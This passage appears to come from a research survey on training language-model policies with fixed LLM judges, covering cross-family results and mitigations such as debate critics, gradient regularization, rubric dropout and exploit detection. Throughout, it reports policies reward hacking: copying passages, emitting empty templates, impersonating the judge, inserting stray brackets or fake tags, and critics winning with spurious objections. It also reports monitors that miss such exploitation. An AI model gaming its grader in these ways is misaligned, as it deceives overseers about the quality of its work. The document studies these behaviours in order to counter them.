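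A developer who keeps the judge fixed can use the most capable model available, even one whose weights they can't access, but can't correct its errors during the run. Updating the judge allows those corrections, but it requires labels from a source more reliable than the judge and usually means using a smaller judge. If that source can check every answer with few resources, as Math-Verify could, it may as well provide the reward. Updating is most useful when reliable checks exist but take too many resources to run on every answer, as with the facts in biographies.

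On tasks where the strong judge is the most reliable source of feedback available, fixing it gives up little, because there is nothing better to update it with. A developer can still freeze the judge for one stage of training, have people examine a sample of the answers it scored highly, and correct or replace it before the next stage. This keeps the judge consistent while the policy learns, and limits how long the policy can earn rewards from any one error.

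## Whether the results hold across model families

A developer who replaces the judge between stages might choose a model from another family. A family is a set of models that one organisation builds from similar data with similar methods, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. The fifth premise in the case for a strong fixed judge is that findings from one family carry over to others. Testing this premise requires three kinds of experiment: training policies with a judge from a different family, training one policy with equally large judges from several families, and showing the answers that fooled one judge to another.

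Much of the evidence so far comes from experiments that vary only the size of the models, such as Raychev and colleagues'. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with a 27-billion-parameter judge, lists experiments with non-Qwen policies as still needed. The table shows the model families used in several training experiments.

| Experiment | Policies | Judges that supplied the reward |
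|---|---|---|
| Raychev and colleagues | Qwen | Qwen |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Qwen | Qwen |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen | OpenAI models |
| Wang | Qwen | Qwen, Llama, OLMo |
| Hong and colleagues | Qwen, Llama | Qwen |
| Zhou | Qwen, Llama, Gemma | Mainly the policy's own model |
| Yue and Vance | Qwen, Llama | Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo, Granite, Claude |

### Training policies from more than one family

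*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, the caregiving study that supplied the fifth premise, trained within a single model family. Its judge was a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, and its policy was a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion. To guard against family bias in the evaluation, the researchers took their main scores from Claude Opus 4.7, so the policy's lead over other methods doesn't depend on a Qwen model's judgments.

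They also inferred from DeepSeek's similar scores that another judge would have driven training in the same direction, but that inference is weaker. If the scores were normally distributed, two judges with a correlation of 0.84 would still rank about 18% of pairs of conversations in opposite orders, and training with one judge would differ from training with the other on those pairs. Part of the reward also came from fixed rules applied to the simulated patient's distress and resistance, and changing the judge would not affect that part.

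*Contextual Candour* (2026), which is about withholding sensitive information from people without permission to see it, also re-scored answers with a second judge. Mistral-Small-4 found leaks in 51% of a Qwen model's answers before GRPO training and 4% afterwards, similar to the results from GPT-4.1-Nano, the first judge. Re-scoring can show that an improvement is real, but it doesn't test whether training with the second judge would have produced the same improvement.

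Yue and Vance provide a better test because they trained both Qwen and Llama policies with judges from six developers. The table gives their results on PopQA, a set of factual questions. A right answer scores 100, "I don't know" scores 50, and a wrong answer scores 0.

| Source of the reward | Qwen policy | Llama policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 65.3 | 80.7 |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 |
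| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.8 | 84.2 |
| Qwen judge, default threshold | 65.5 | 81.7 |
| Qwen judge, accepting 50% of the untrained policy's answers | 70.4 | 74.3 |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% | 66.9 | 69.0 |

Both policies did about as well with Sonnet, a much stronger judge from neither policy's family, as with the answer key. Both also improved on the two other question sets. This is good evidence that a strong fixed judge can train policies from other families. However, Sonnet also audited answers that the key had rejected, so the scores may overstate the accuracy of the policies it trained. The result may also depend on the KL divergence penalty that kept every policy close to its starting point. Without that penalty, two Llama runs with a lenient judge lost half their accuracy.

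The acceptance threshold explains most of the Qwen judge's apparent bias toward its own family. When the judge accepted half of each untrained policy's answers, the Qwen policy gained 5 points and the Llama policy lost 6. The untrained Llama policy was right about four times in five, so a judge that accepts only half of its answers must reject at least three-eighths of the right ones. When Yue and Vance let the judge accept as many answers as were correct according to the answer key, the Llama policy scored between 81 and 82. A threshold that suits one policy can therefore harm another, regardless of model family.

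### The same reward, different exploits

Policies from different families can also exploit the same reward in different ways. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages and rewarded them for staying faithful to the passages. Qwen3.5-9B learned to copy the passages, and by the end of training 81% of its answers contained no sentence of its own. Its reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, while its exact-match score, which measures how often it gave the correct answer, fell from 45.5 to 27.6. Llama-3.1-8B instead learned to use an empty template, with sentences such as "A film was made." Its reward was 99.8 and its exact-match score was 0.5.

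This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding about a policy's existing habits. It also fits Liu and colleagues' results, which differed between Llama and Qwen policies.

Copying also occurs outside the Qwen family. *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) found it in policies from three families, all trained to answer from retrieved passages. On biomedical questions, the trained policies averaged 0.21 accuracy against 0.51 for the untrained model, counting only answers that a policy stated itself. A judge without reference answers would still have rated the copied text as highly faithful. However, Nagori did not train the policies on a judge's scores. The rewards were quick-to-compute measures of word overlap, meant to stand in for the criteria that judges apply, and copying is an obvious way to raise word overlap. The study shows that several families learn to produce text that misleads judges,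 but it doesn't show whether they all would if trained on a judge's own scores. The Llama policy with the empty template suggests that they might not.

One result about judges does seem to hold when the policy model changes. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with four different claim checkers, which are models that test whether a passage supports a claim. Whether the policy could learn from a checker depended on the distribution of the checker's scores during training, not on its accuracy on a fixed test. The researchers repeated the work with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Xie and colleagues' probes, which used a single policy, had suggested the same thing.

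### Equally large judges resist unequally

Wang trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, which started at 33% accuracy, with judges from three families. The table again gives the plateau, which is the average fooled fraction late in training.

| Judge | Parameters | AUC | Plateau | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 0.844 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.885 | 0.37 | 33% |
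| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.762 | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.842 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 0.759 | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 0.829 | 0.85 | 21% |

At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the plateau was 0.37 for the Qwen judge, 0.67 for the Llama judge and 0.85 for the OLMo judge. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge resisted exploitation no better than a Qwen judge less than half its size, so a developer can't infer a judge's resistance from its parameter count.

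The larger judge did better within each family. The evidence is strongest for Qwen, because the larger and smaller Llama and OLMo judges come from different releases and may differ in more than size. For OLMo, the 95% interval for the difference also touches zero. Zhao and colleagues' tests with empty answers showed that larger judges are not better at resisting every exploit.

AUC explains much of the variation between families. Across all seven judges that trained this policy, AUC had a rank correlation of −0.89 with the plateau. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had plateaus of 0.67 and 0.82 despite having almost the same AUC. The larger OLMo judge's plateau was also about 0.16 higher than a line fitted to Wang's earlier runs had predicted from its AUC.

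All of Wang's policies were Qwen2.5 models, so the Qwen judge may have had an advantage because it is better at checking arithmetic or at spotting mistakes in text from its own model family. Training a Llama policy with the same judges would help separate these explanations.

Shen and colleagues compared judges from three families before training, on fixed answers to arithmetic problems. On a scale where an answer key scores 100, their yes-or-no reward scored 88.0 with Qwen3-8B and 82.0 with Llama-3.1-8B. But the ranking of the families depended on how the researchers extracted the score. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma judge scored 12.5 points higher than the Llama judge when both graded with rubrics, but 31.5 points lower under another method. The lenient Qwen3 grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison showed that Qwen judges don't lead on every task.

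The judge's acceptance threshold can also create or hide differences between families. In Yue and Vance's runs, when each judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the Llama policy learned to refuse questions about 42% of the former-state capitals it had known with the Qwen judge and 38% with the Mistral judge. It lost only 3% with Gemma and 7% with OLMo. When the researchers tightened every judge to accept 35% of answers, the policy lost about 90% or more with all four.

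### Whether one judge catches what fooled another

A second judge is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes. Wang had Llama-3.2-3B score wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges, without further training. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly fooled the Llama judge. Its fooled fraction was 0.05 on the smaller policy's answers and −0.18 on the larger policy's. A negative value means that the Llama judge accepted these answers less often than wrong answers from before training. Answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges partly fooled it too, with fractions from 0.07 to 0.36.

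Perhaps a weak judge makes errors that other models don't share, while an answer has to look right to most models before it can fool a better judge. One simple version of this idea is that weak judges mainly miss arithmetic slips. Wang's sample of answers that fooled the judges rules this out, since such slips made up 10 of 40 answers under the weakest Qwen judge and 9 of 40 under the strongest. Some of the transfer from the strongest judge is also spurious, because the grading program misread right answers as wrong.

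Zhou found more transfer in answers from the Qwen3 policy that had trained on its own verdicts. The table shows the share of that policy's wrong answers that each judge accepted. The last column gives the result of applying Wang's formula to those rates, but Zhou set the acceptance thresholds differently, so the values can't be compared with Wang's.

| Judge | Before training | After training | Fooled fraction |
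|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.17 |

In percentage points, acceptance rates for wrong answers rose most for the Qwen judges, which is consistent with the policy having learned to exploit its own family's weaknesses. But Gemma's rate had less room to rise, and relative to that room it rose about as much as the Qwen judges' rates. Only Llama did much better, but it also accepted fewer right answers after the policy was trained (65%, down from 75%), so it had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

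After training, all three judges on Zhou's panel (Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama) accepted the same 581 wrong answers. If their verdicts had been independent, that number would have been about 497. Most of the overlap therefore comes from each judge accepting many wrong answers on its own, and a smaller part from weaknesses the families share.

Whether judges share an error also depends on the kind of error. On questions used in training, Yue and Vance's judges accepted wrong answers from the policies they had trained more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points. A judge from another family would have caught many of those answers. The judges' wrongful rejections overlapped far more. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Strict judges would share many rejections by chance, but the figure would be only 65% if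 each independently rejected 60% of right answers. A majority vote of five judges therefore gave no protection against wrongful rejections, and the two policies lost 85% and 95% of the capitals of former states that they had known.

Exploits based on style should transfer between judges that have similar style preferences. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* measured the preferences of five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They mostly preferred text with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose, but they disagreed about length. The Llama judge and both Gemini judges preferred longer answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred concise ones. A policy that learns to add headings, as Su's did under GPT-4o, could probably get higher scores from most of these judges, whereas padding would work on only some.

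### When the judge and the policy are related

A judge from the policy's own model family may score its answers too highly because their style is familiar. *PromptOps* (2026) lists this self-preference among the known biases of judges and adds that choosing a more capable judge does not eliminate such biases. A judge from a different family may also favor the policy's answers if the policy was trained on text that the judge or a closely related model wrote, because the answers resemble that text. Researchers call this preference leakage.

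Self-preference is hard to measure because the answers from a judge's own family may actually be better. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) avoids this problem by planting errors. Models answered questions from altered source passages, and judges then checked the answers against the originals. For each answer, the researchers compared the judge that had written it with judges that hadn't. They found no robust evidence that judges broadly miss errors in their own model's answers. But the test concerns contradictions of a source, which a judge can check directly. A preference for familiar style would have more influence on how a judge rates an essay or a story.

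A judge that is lenient toward all answers can also appear to prefer its own. In a pilot of 30 cases, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) compared how two models handled questions that their source material only partly covered. Haiku's own answers led by 0.10 when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, but the lead disappeared when Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge. Sonnet also found many more unsupported claims in both models' answers, so the researchers attributed most of the difference to Haiku's leniency. The original lead was only just distinguishable from zero, and they tested no judge from outside the Claude family.

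None of these measurements involved training, where self-preference may matter less than it does when comparing models. GRPO cancels any bonus that every answer in a group receives, so a judge's stylistic bias changes the policy only when it raises the scores of some answers more than others. The bias could therefore have more effect when the judge comes from a different family, because the policy starts further from the style that judge rewards.

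Wang's runs hint that policies adopt the style of the judge's model family. Under the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, the Qwen policies stopped marking their final answer with hash signs and began writing "The answer is", a common Llama style. The larger policy also dropped the hash signs under a small Qwen3 judge, so the Llama judge may not fully explain the change.

Yue and Vance saw a clearer case, in which the policy wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs where the grader favoured long answers. The Llama policy trained with the OLMo judge began answering one question set in full sentences and corrected about a third of its previously wrong answers, so adopting a judge's preferences can do some good. Their Qwen judge showed no sign of favouring its own family. At the strictest threshold, it made the Qwen policy refuse to name 82% of the former-state capitals it had known,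 and none of the other three judges produced a higher share. However, the judge and policy came from different Qwen generations and may have had little style in common.

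## What can be added to a fixed judge

Choosing a judge from another model family changes which errors a policy can exploit but doesn't eliminate exploitable errors. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", unless developers add something to prevent it. Researchers have tried adding a critic, a second judge for difficult cases, changes to how the policy learns, and checks before and during training.

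### A critic that argues against each answer

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

With the judge alone, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the policy learned to exploit the judge by impersonating it in comments added to solutions. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

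In the alternative, called debate, the same model writes a solution as the solver, then argues as the critic that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both texts before voting on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is still its share of the votes, and the critic receives the rest. A trick that would fool the judge alone therefore earns less reward once the critic learns to expose it. The critic is needed only during training.

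With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the key. The two-point gain is based on three runs without a critic and four with one. Avoiding a decline is more useful than the gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

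Some of this stability may come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. But slower learning doesn't easily explain the higher peak. When the researchers matched solvers and critics from different stages of training, both seemed to have stopped improving well before the end, so the run wasn't simply too short for a decline to appear.

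The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments its critiques grew longer, the judge ruled for it on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but leave less room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limits, the critic's output claimed in bold type and capital letters that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Instructing it to be honest and to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, with a Qwen3 policy, in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

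The critic helped more when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the policy then exploited the judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the exploitation, and letting the solver reply to the critique, which did not help with the normal judge, slowed it further. With both additions, the policy nearly matched the accuracy it had reached with a critic and the normal judge.

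Several simpler measures failed. In a preliminary test, the researchers showed the judge two solutions and asked it to choose the better one, expecting a correct solution to expose the flaws in a wrong one. The policy exploited this judge faster than one that scored single solutions, because the judge's choices depended on more than correctness. Requiring short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the later decline worse. Using critics that didn't learn during training gave results similar to or worse than using no critic.

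It is unclear how much a critic would add to a strong judge. A critic that shares a weak policy's weights may find few mathematical errors that the judge would miss. However, some exploits that worked on strong judges were very simple. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the 72-billion-parameter judge failed to detect that an answer contained only an opening phrase, which even a weak critic could point out.

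### Sending only uncertain comparisons to a strong judge

A strong judge that reasons before each verdict may be too slow to score every answer. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a small judge for most comparisons and send the rest to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

The small judge is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 6,766 pairs of answers that people had compared. It estimates how much better one answer is than another, and also how far the pair lies from its training data. If that distance exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides whether the first answer is better, the second is better or they are tied. With $K$ answers to a prompt, the advantage of answer $i$ is its average lead over the others:

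$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d_{ij}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the estimated difference between answers $i$ and $j$, from whichever judge compared them.

The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to mislead judges with style, when the researchers sent either the most uncertain pairs or random pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

| Share of pairs sent | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, uncertain pairs sent |
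|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 seconds |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 seconds |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 seconds |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 seconds |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 seconds |

Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gained about 70% of the possible improvement in just over half the time. DeepSeek-R1 also took longer on the uncertain pairs than on random ones, which suggests that they were harder.

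The benefits in training were smaller. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on about 20,000 prompts. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 28.1% with the small judge alone, 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 decided the most uncertain 18% of comparisons, and 28.5% when DeepSeek-R1 decided a similar number chosen at random. Results on MT-Bench, another benchmark, were less consistent. The researchers didn't measure whether the policy exploited either judge.

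The method should help most when a policy drifts toward answers unlike those in the small judge's training data. It protects less against errors the small judge makes with high confidence. If that judge learned from its training pairs that longer answers are better, it may favor a padded answer with high confidence, and the method would then never send the comparison to DeepSeek-R1. The method also relies on pairwise comparisons, the format that failed in Kenton and colleagues' test.

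### Avoiding narrow peaks in the judge's score

Some exploits work only with very specific wording. For example, a wrong answer might get a high score with a certain arrangement of brackets and a low score if the brackets change slightly. Small edits rarely change the real quality of an answer that much, so a high score that drops after a small edit is a sign of error in the judge.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train the policy to prefer broad peaks. If $J(\phi)$ is the average score of a policy with weights $\phi$, training maximizes

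$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

The gradient $\nabla J$ measures how sharply the score responds to small changes in the weights, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the trainer calculates the gradient, moves the weights slightly in that direction and calculates it again. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to correct the update. Both calculations use the same answers and scores, so the method needs no extra calls to the judge. In one experiment, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which was small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

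Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on school arithmetic with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge that had the correct answers. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Training | 0.5-billion-parameter policy | 1.5-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge alone | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, with a KL divergence penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, with gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |
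| Answer key | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Without regularization, the policies exploited the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. Gradient regularization recovered most of the loss and beat the KL penalty, which had failed to prevent exploitation in Liu and colleagues' experiments. But the researchers didn't tune the strength of either penalty for this task. The very low starting scores probably also reflect an unfamiliar answer format, so some of the gains may come from learning that format.

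The method can also reduce the need for a larger judge. For the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with gradient regularization gave about the same accuracy as a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge without it. The two runs took 84 and 88 minutes, so the smaller judge's main advantage is its lower memory use.

Ackermann and colleagues prove a link between broad peaks and accurate scores, but only under assumptions that don't strictly hold for language models. In arithmetic, a correct answer is a narrow peak, since changing one digit makes it wrong. A judge's error can also form a broad peak, and gradient regularization could then steer the policy toward the error. This may apply to the error that Su's policy exploited, GPT-4o's tendency to accept wrong answers with headings and bullet points, because many different answers can share that style.

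### Changing the rubric's criteria at every step

*Rubric Dropout* removes a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each step, to keep policies from learning a template that satisfies a fixed rubric. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge grades the full rubric anyway, so the method adds no judge calls.

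The paper trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy's reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with the full rubric, and 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. Its average score over the last 200 steps was 50.4 with the full rubric and 57.4 with dropout. In medicine the difference was only 1.9 points. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so dropping criteria mainly slows the decline.

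Dropping too many criteria can do harm. In medicine, the average score was slightly lower with 60% of the criteria removed than with the full rubric. Dropping criteria independently also rarely removes a requirement that several of them repeat. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group improved the results further for every policy size.

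### Screening the judge before training

Exposure, the expected number of rewards a trick earns per step, can also serve as a check before training. Lyu and colleagues estimated the policy's tendencies from 4,000 answers, about 5% as many as in one of their training runs. They tested each judge by submitting every trick as the answer to 471 problems.

Capable judges can differ widely on this test. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone opening brace as the correct answer to 85% of the problems. With the same prompt, Qwen3.8-27B never accepted the brace, and it accepted each of the other tricks at most 1.5% of the time.

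Exposure also predicted whether exploitation would occur. In 13 of 21 runs on hard problems with policies that had been taught tricks, at least one trick was expected to earn 1.92 or more rewards per step. The policy exploited its judge in 12 of those 13 runs and in none of the other eight. Lyu and colleagues set this threshold using some of the same runs, but it also correctly predicted the outcome of eight of nine runs with judges they had held back.

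The result depends on how long training lasts. In the main runs, the first exploit took hold at roughly step

$$t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}$$

where $x$ is the exposure of the trick. A trick with an exposure of 4 would take hold around step 67, and one with an exposure of 0.2 around step 1,500. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the runs lasted only 300 steps.

Blocking a single trick achieves little. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one trick, and each time the policy exploited the judge with another. In the two runs where the rule blocked the trick the policy had originally ended up using, it delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps. Screening is therefore better for choosing a judge than for patching one. Like the tests of Zhao and colleagues' retrained judges, it covers only tricks that the developer already knows.

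### Finding exploitation in the training records

Exploits that nobody anticipated can leave traces in the policy's answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests whether a language model can find these traces. The researchers created the judge's bias themselves so that they would know when exploitation began. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 judge, and added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words.

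The policy exploited the added bias in six of eight runs. It did so earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, because ordinary training made that feature more common. In the other two runs, the feature was probably too rare for the policy to discover in time.

The detector is an agent that receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from each step, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes a trick that might explain the rising scores, counts how often that trick appears and estimates when it began to spread. With the best underlying model, these estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from one run in which the trick spread gradually.

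Comparing answers over time seems essential. Two simpler monitors, which read the policy's reasoning one step at a time, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. A single answer that praises itself may look harmless, and the problem becomes clear only when nearly every answer does it.

All six runs contained exploitation, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The added biases were also simpler than many real ones. The agent would probably have more trouble with errors that leave no common phrase or format, such as fluent solutions that each contain different mistakes. A detector only indicates which checkpoint to return to, so the developer still has to change the judge or the reward. The signal Mahmoud and colleagues proposed, based on the policy's own probabilities, serves the same purpose with less computation.

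### Which measures have been tested with a stronger judge

| Measure | Policy | Judge | Was the judge stronger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | No, except briefly at the start |
| Sending uncertain pairs to a second judge | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion, with DeepSeek-R1 | Only DeepSeek-R1 |
| Gradient regularization | Qwen2.5, 0.5 and 1.5 billion | Qwen, 1.5 to 4 billion | Yes, for the smaller policy |
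| Rubric dropout | Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 billion | GPT-4o-mini | Probably for the smallest policy |
| Screening | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Seven models, 0.5 to 35 billion | In some runs |
| Detection | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3.5, 27 billion, with an added bias | Yes |

Of these measures, only gradient regularization and, with the smallest policy, rubric dropout have reduced exploitation in training with a judge that was probably stronger than the policy. The judge used with gradient regularization had at most 4 billion parameters. Screening and detection were tested with larger judges, but the researchers had taught the policy the tricks in one case and built the bias into the reward in the other. None of the experiments tested whether a critic would prevent a weak policy from exploiting a much stronger judge.

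### Using the stronger model as a teacher

A developer can also use the stronger model as a teacher, without having it score answers. In on-policy distillation, the weaker model writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability that it would have written each token at that point. Training then moves the weaker model's probabilities toward the teacher's. As in reinforcement learning, the weaker model learns from its own answers, so it gets feedback on the situations its own mistakes create.

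For a token $y_t$ that follows the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$, the reward can be written as

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{policy}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The average of this reward over the policy's possible next tokens is the negative KL divergence from the teacher. This average never exceeds zero and equals zero only when the two models' probabilities match.

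This removes the single score that a policy can inflate by repeating a trick. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to any answer with a certain flawed opening. That opening earns 0.9 whether the policy uses it in 1% of its answers or in 90%. Now suppose the opening is a single token that the teacher gives a 1% probability. The reward for that token falls as the policy uses it more, from about −3.9 when it appears in half the answers to −4.5 when it appears in 90%.

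Distillation also uses the stronger model's ability to solve problems rather than grade them, which can be an advantage. Zhou's judge could solve nearly all of the problems but still accepted most of the policy's wrong answers. As a teacher, the same model would guide the policy toward solutions that the judge could write itself.

*Qwen3 Technical Report* compares distillation with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The distilled model solved 74.4% of problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, compared with 67.6% after reinforcement learning, and distillation used about a tenth of the GPU time. A program can check the answers to these tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how distillation would compare with reinforcement learning that uses a fixed judge.

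The method requires more access to the teacher than judging does, because the developer needs the teacher's probabilities for text that another model generated. Many hosted models return only their own text or the probabilities of a few likely tokens. The two models should also divide text into the same tokens, which is usually true within a model family but not between families such as Qwen and Llama. With open weights, the computation is modest because the teacher processes each answer once and doesn't generate any reasoning.

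Distillation has its own problems. The policy copies the teacher's factual errors and bad habits along with its skills. The teacher's probabilities may also be a poor guide when the policy has begun a response with strange or mistaken text that the teacher would never have written. A small policy that can't match the teacher everywhere might drift toward text where matching is easy, such as repetition.

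The teacher's own ability is the main limit on distillation. Once the policy writes as the teacher does, distillation can't improve it further, but a judge can still reward an answer better than any it could write. This advantage matters most for tasks where good work is easier to recognize than to produce. A developer could distill first and then train on the judge's scores for those tasks, but the second stage would bring back the risk of exploitation.
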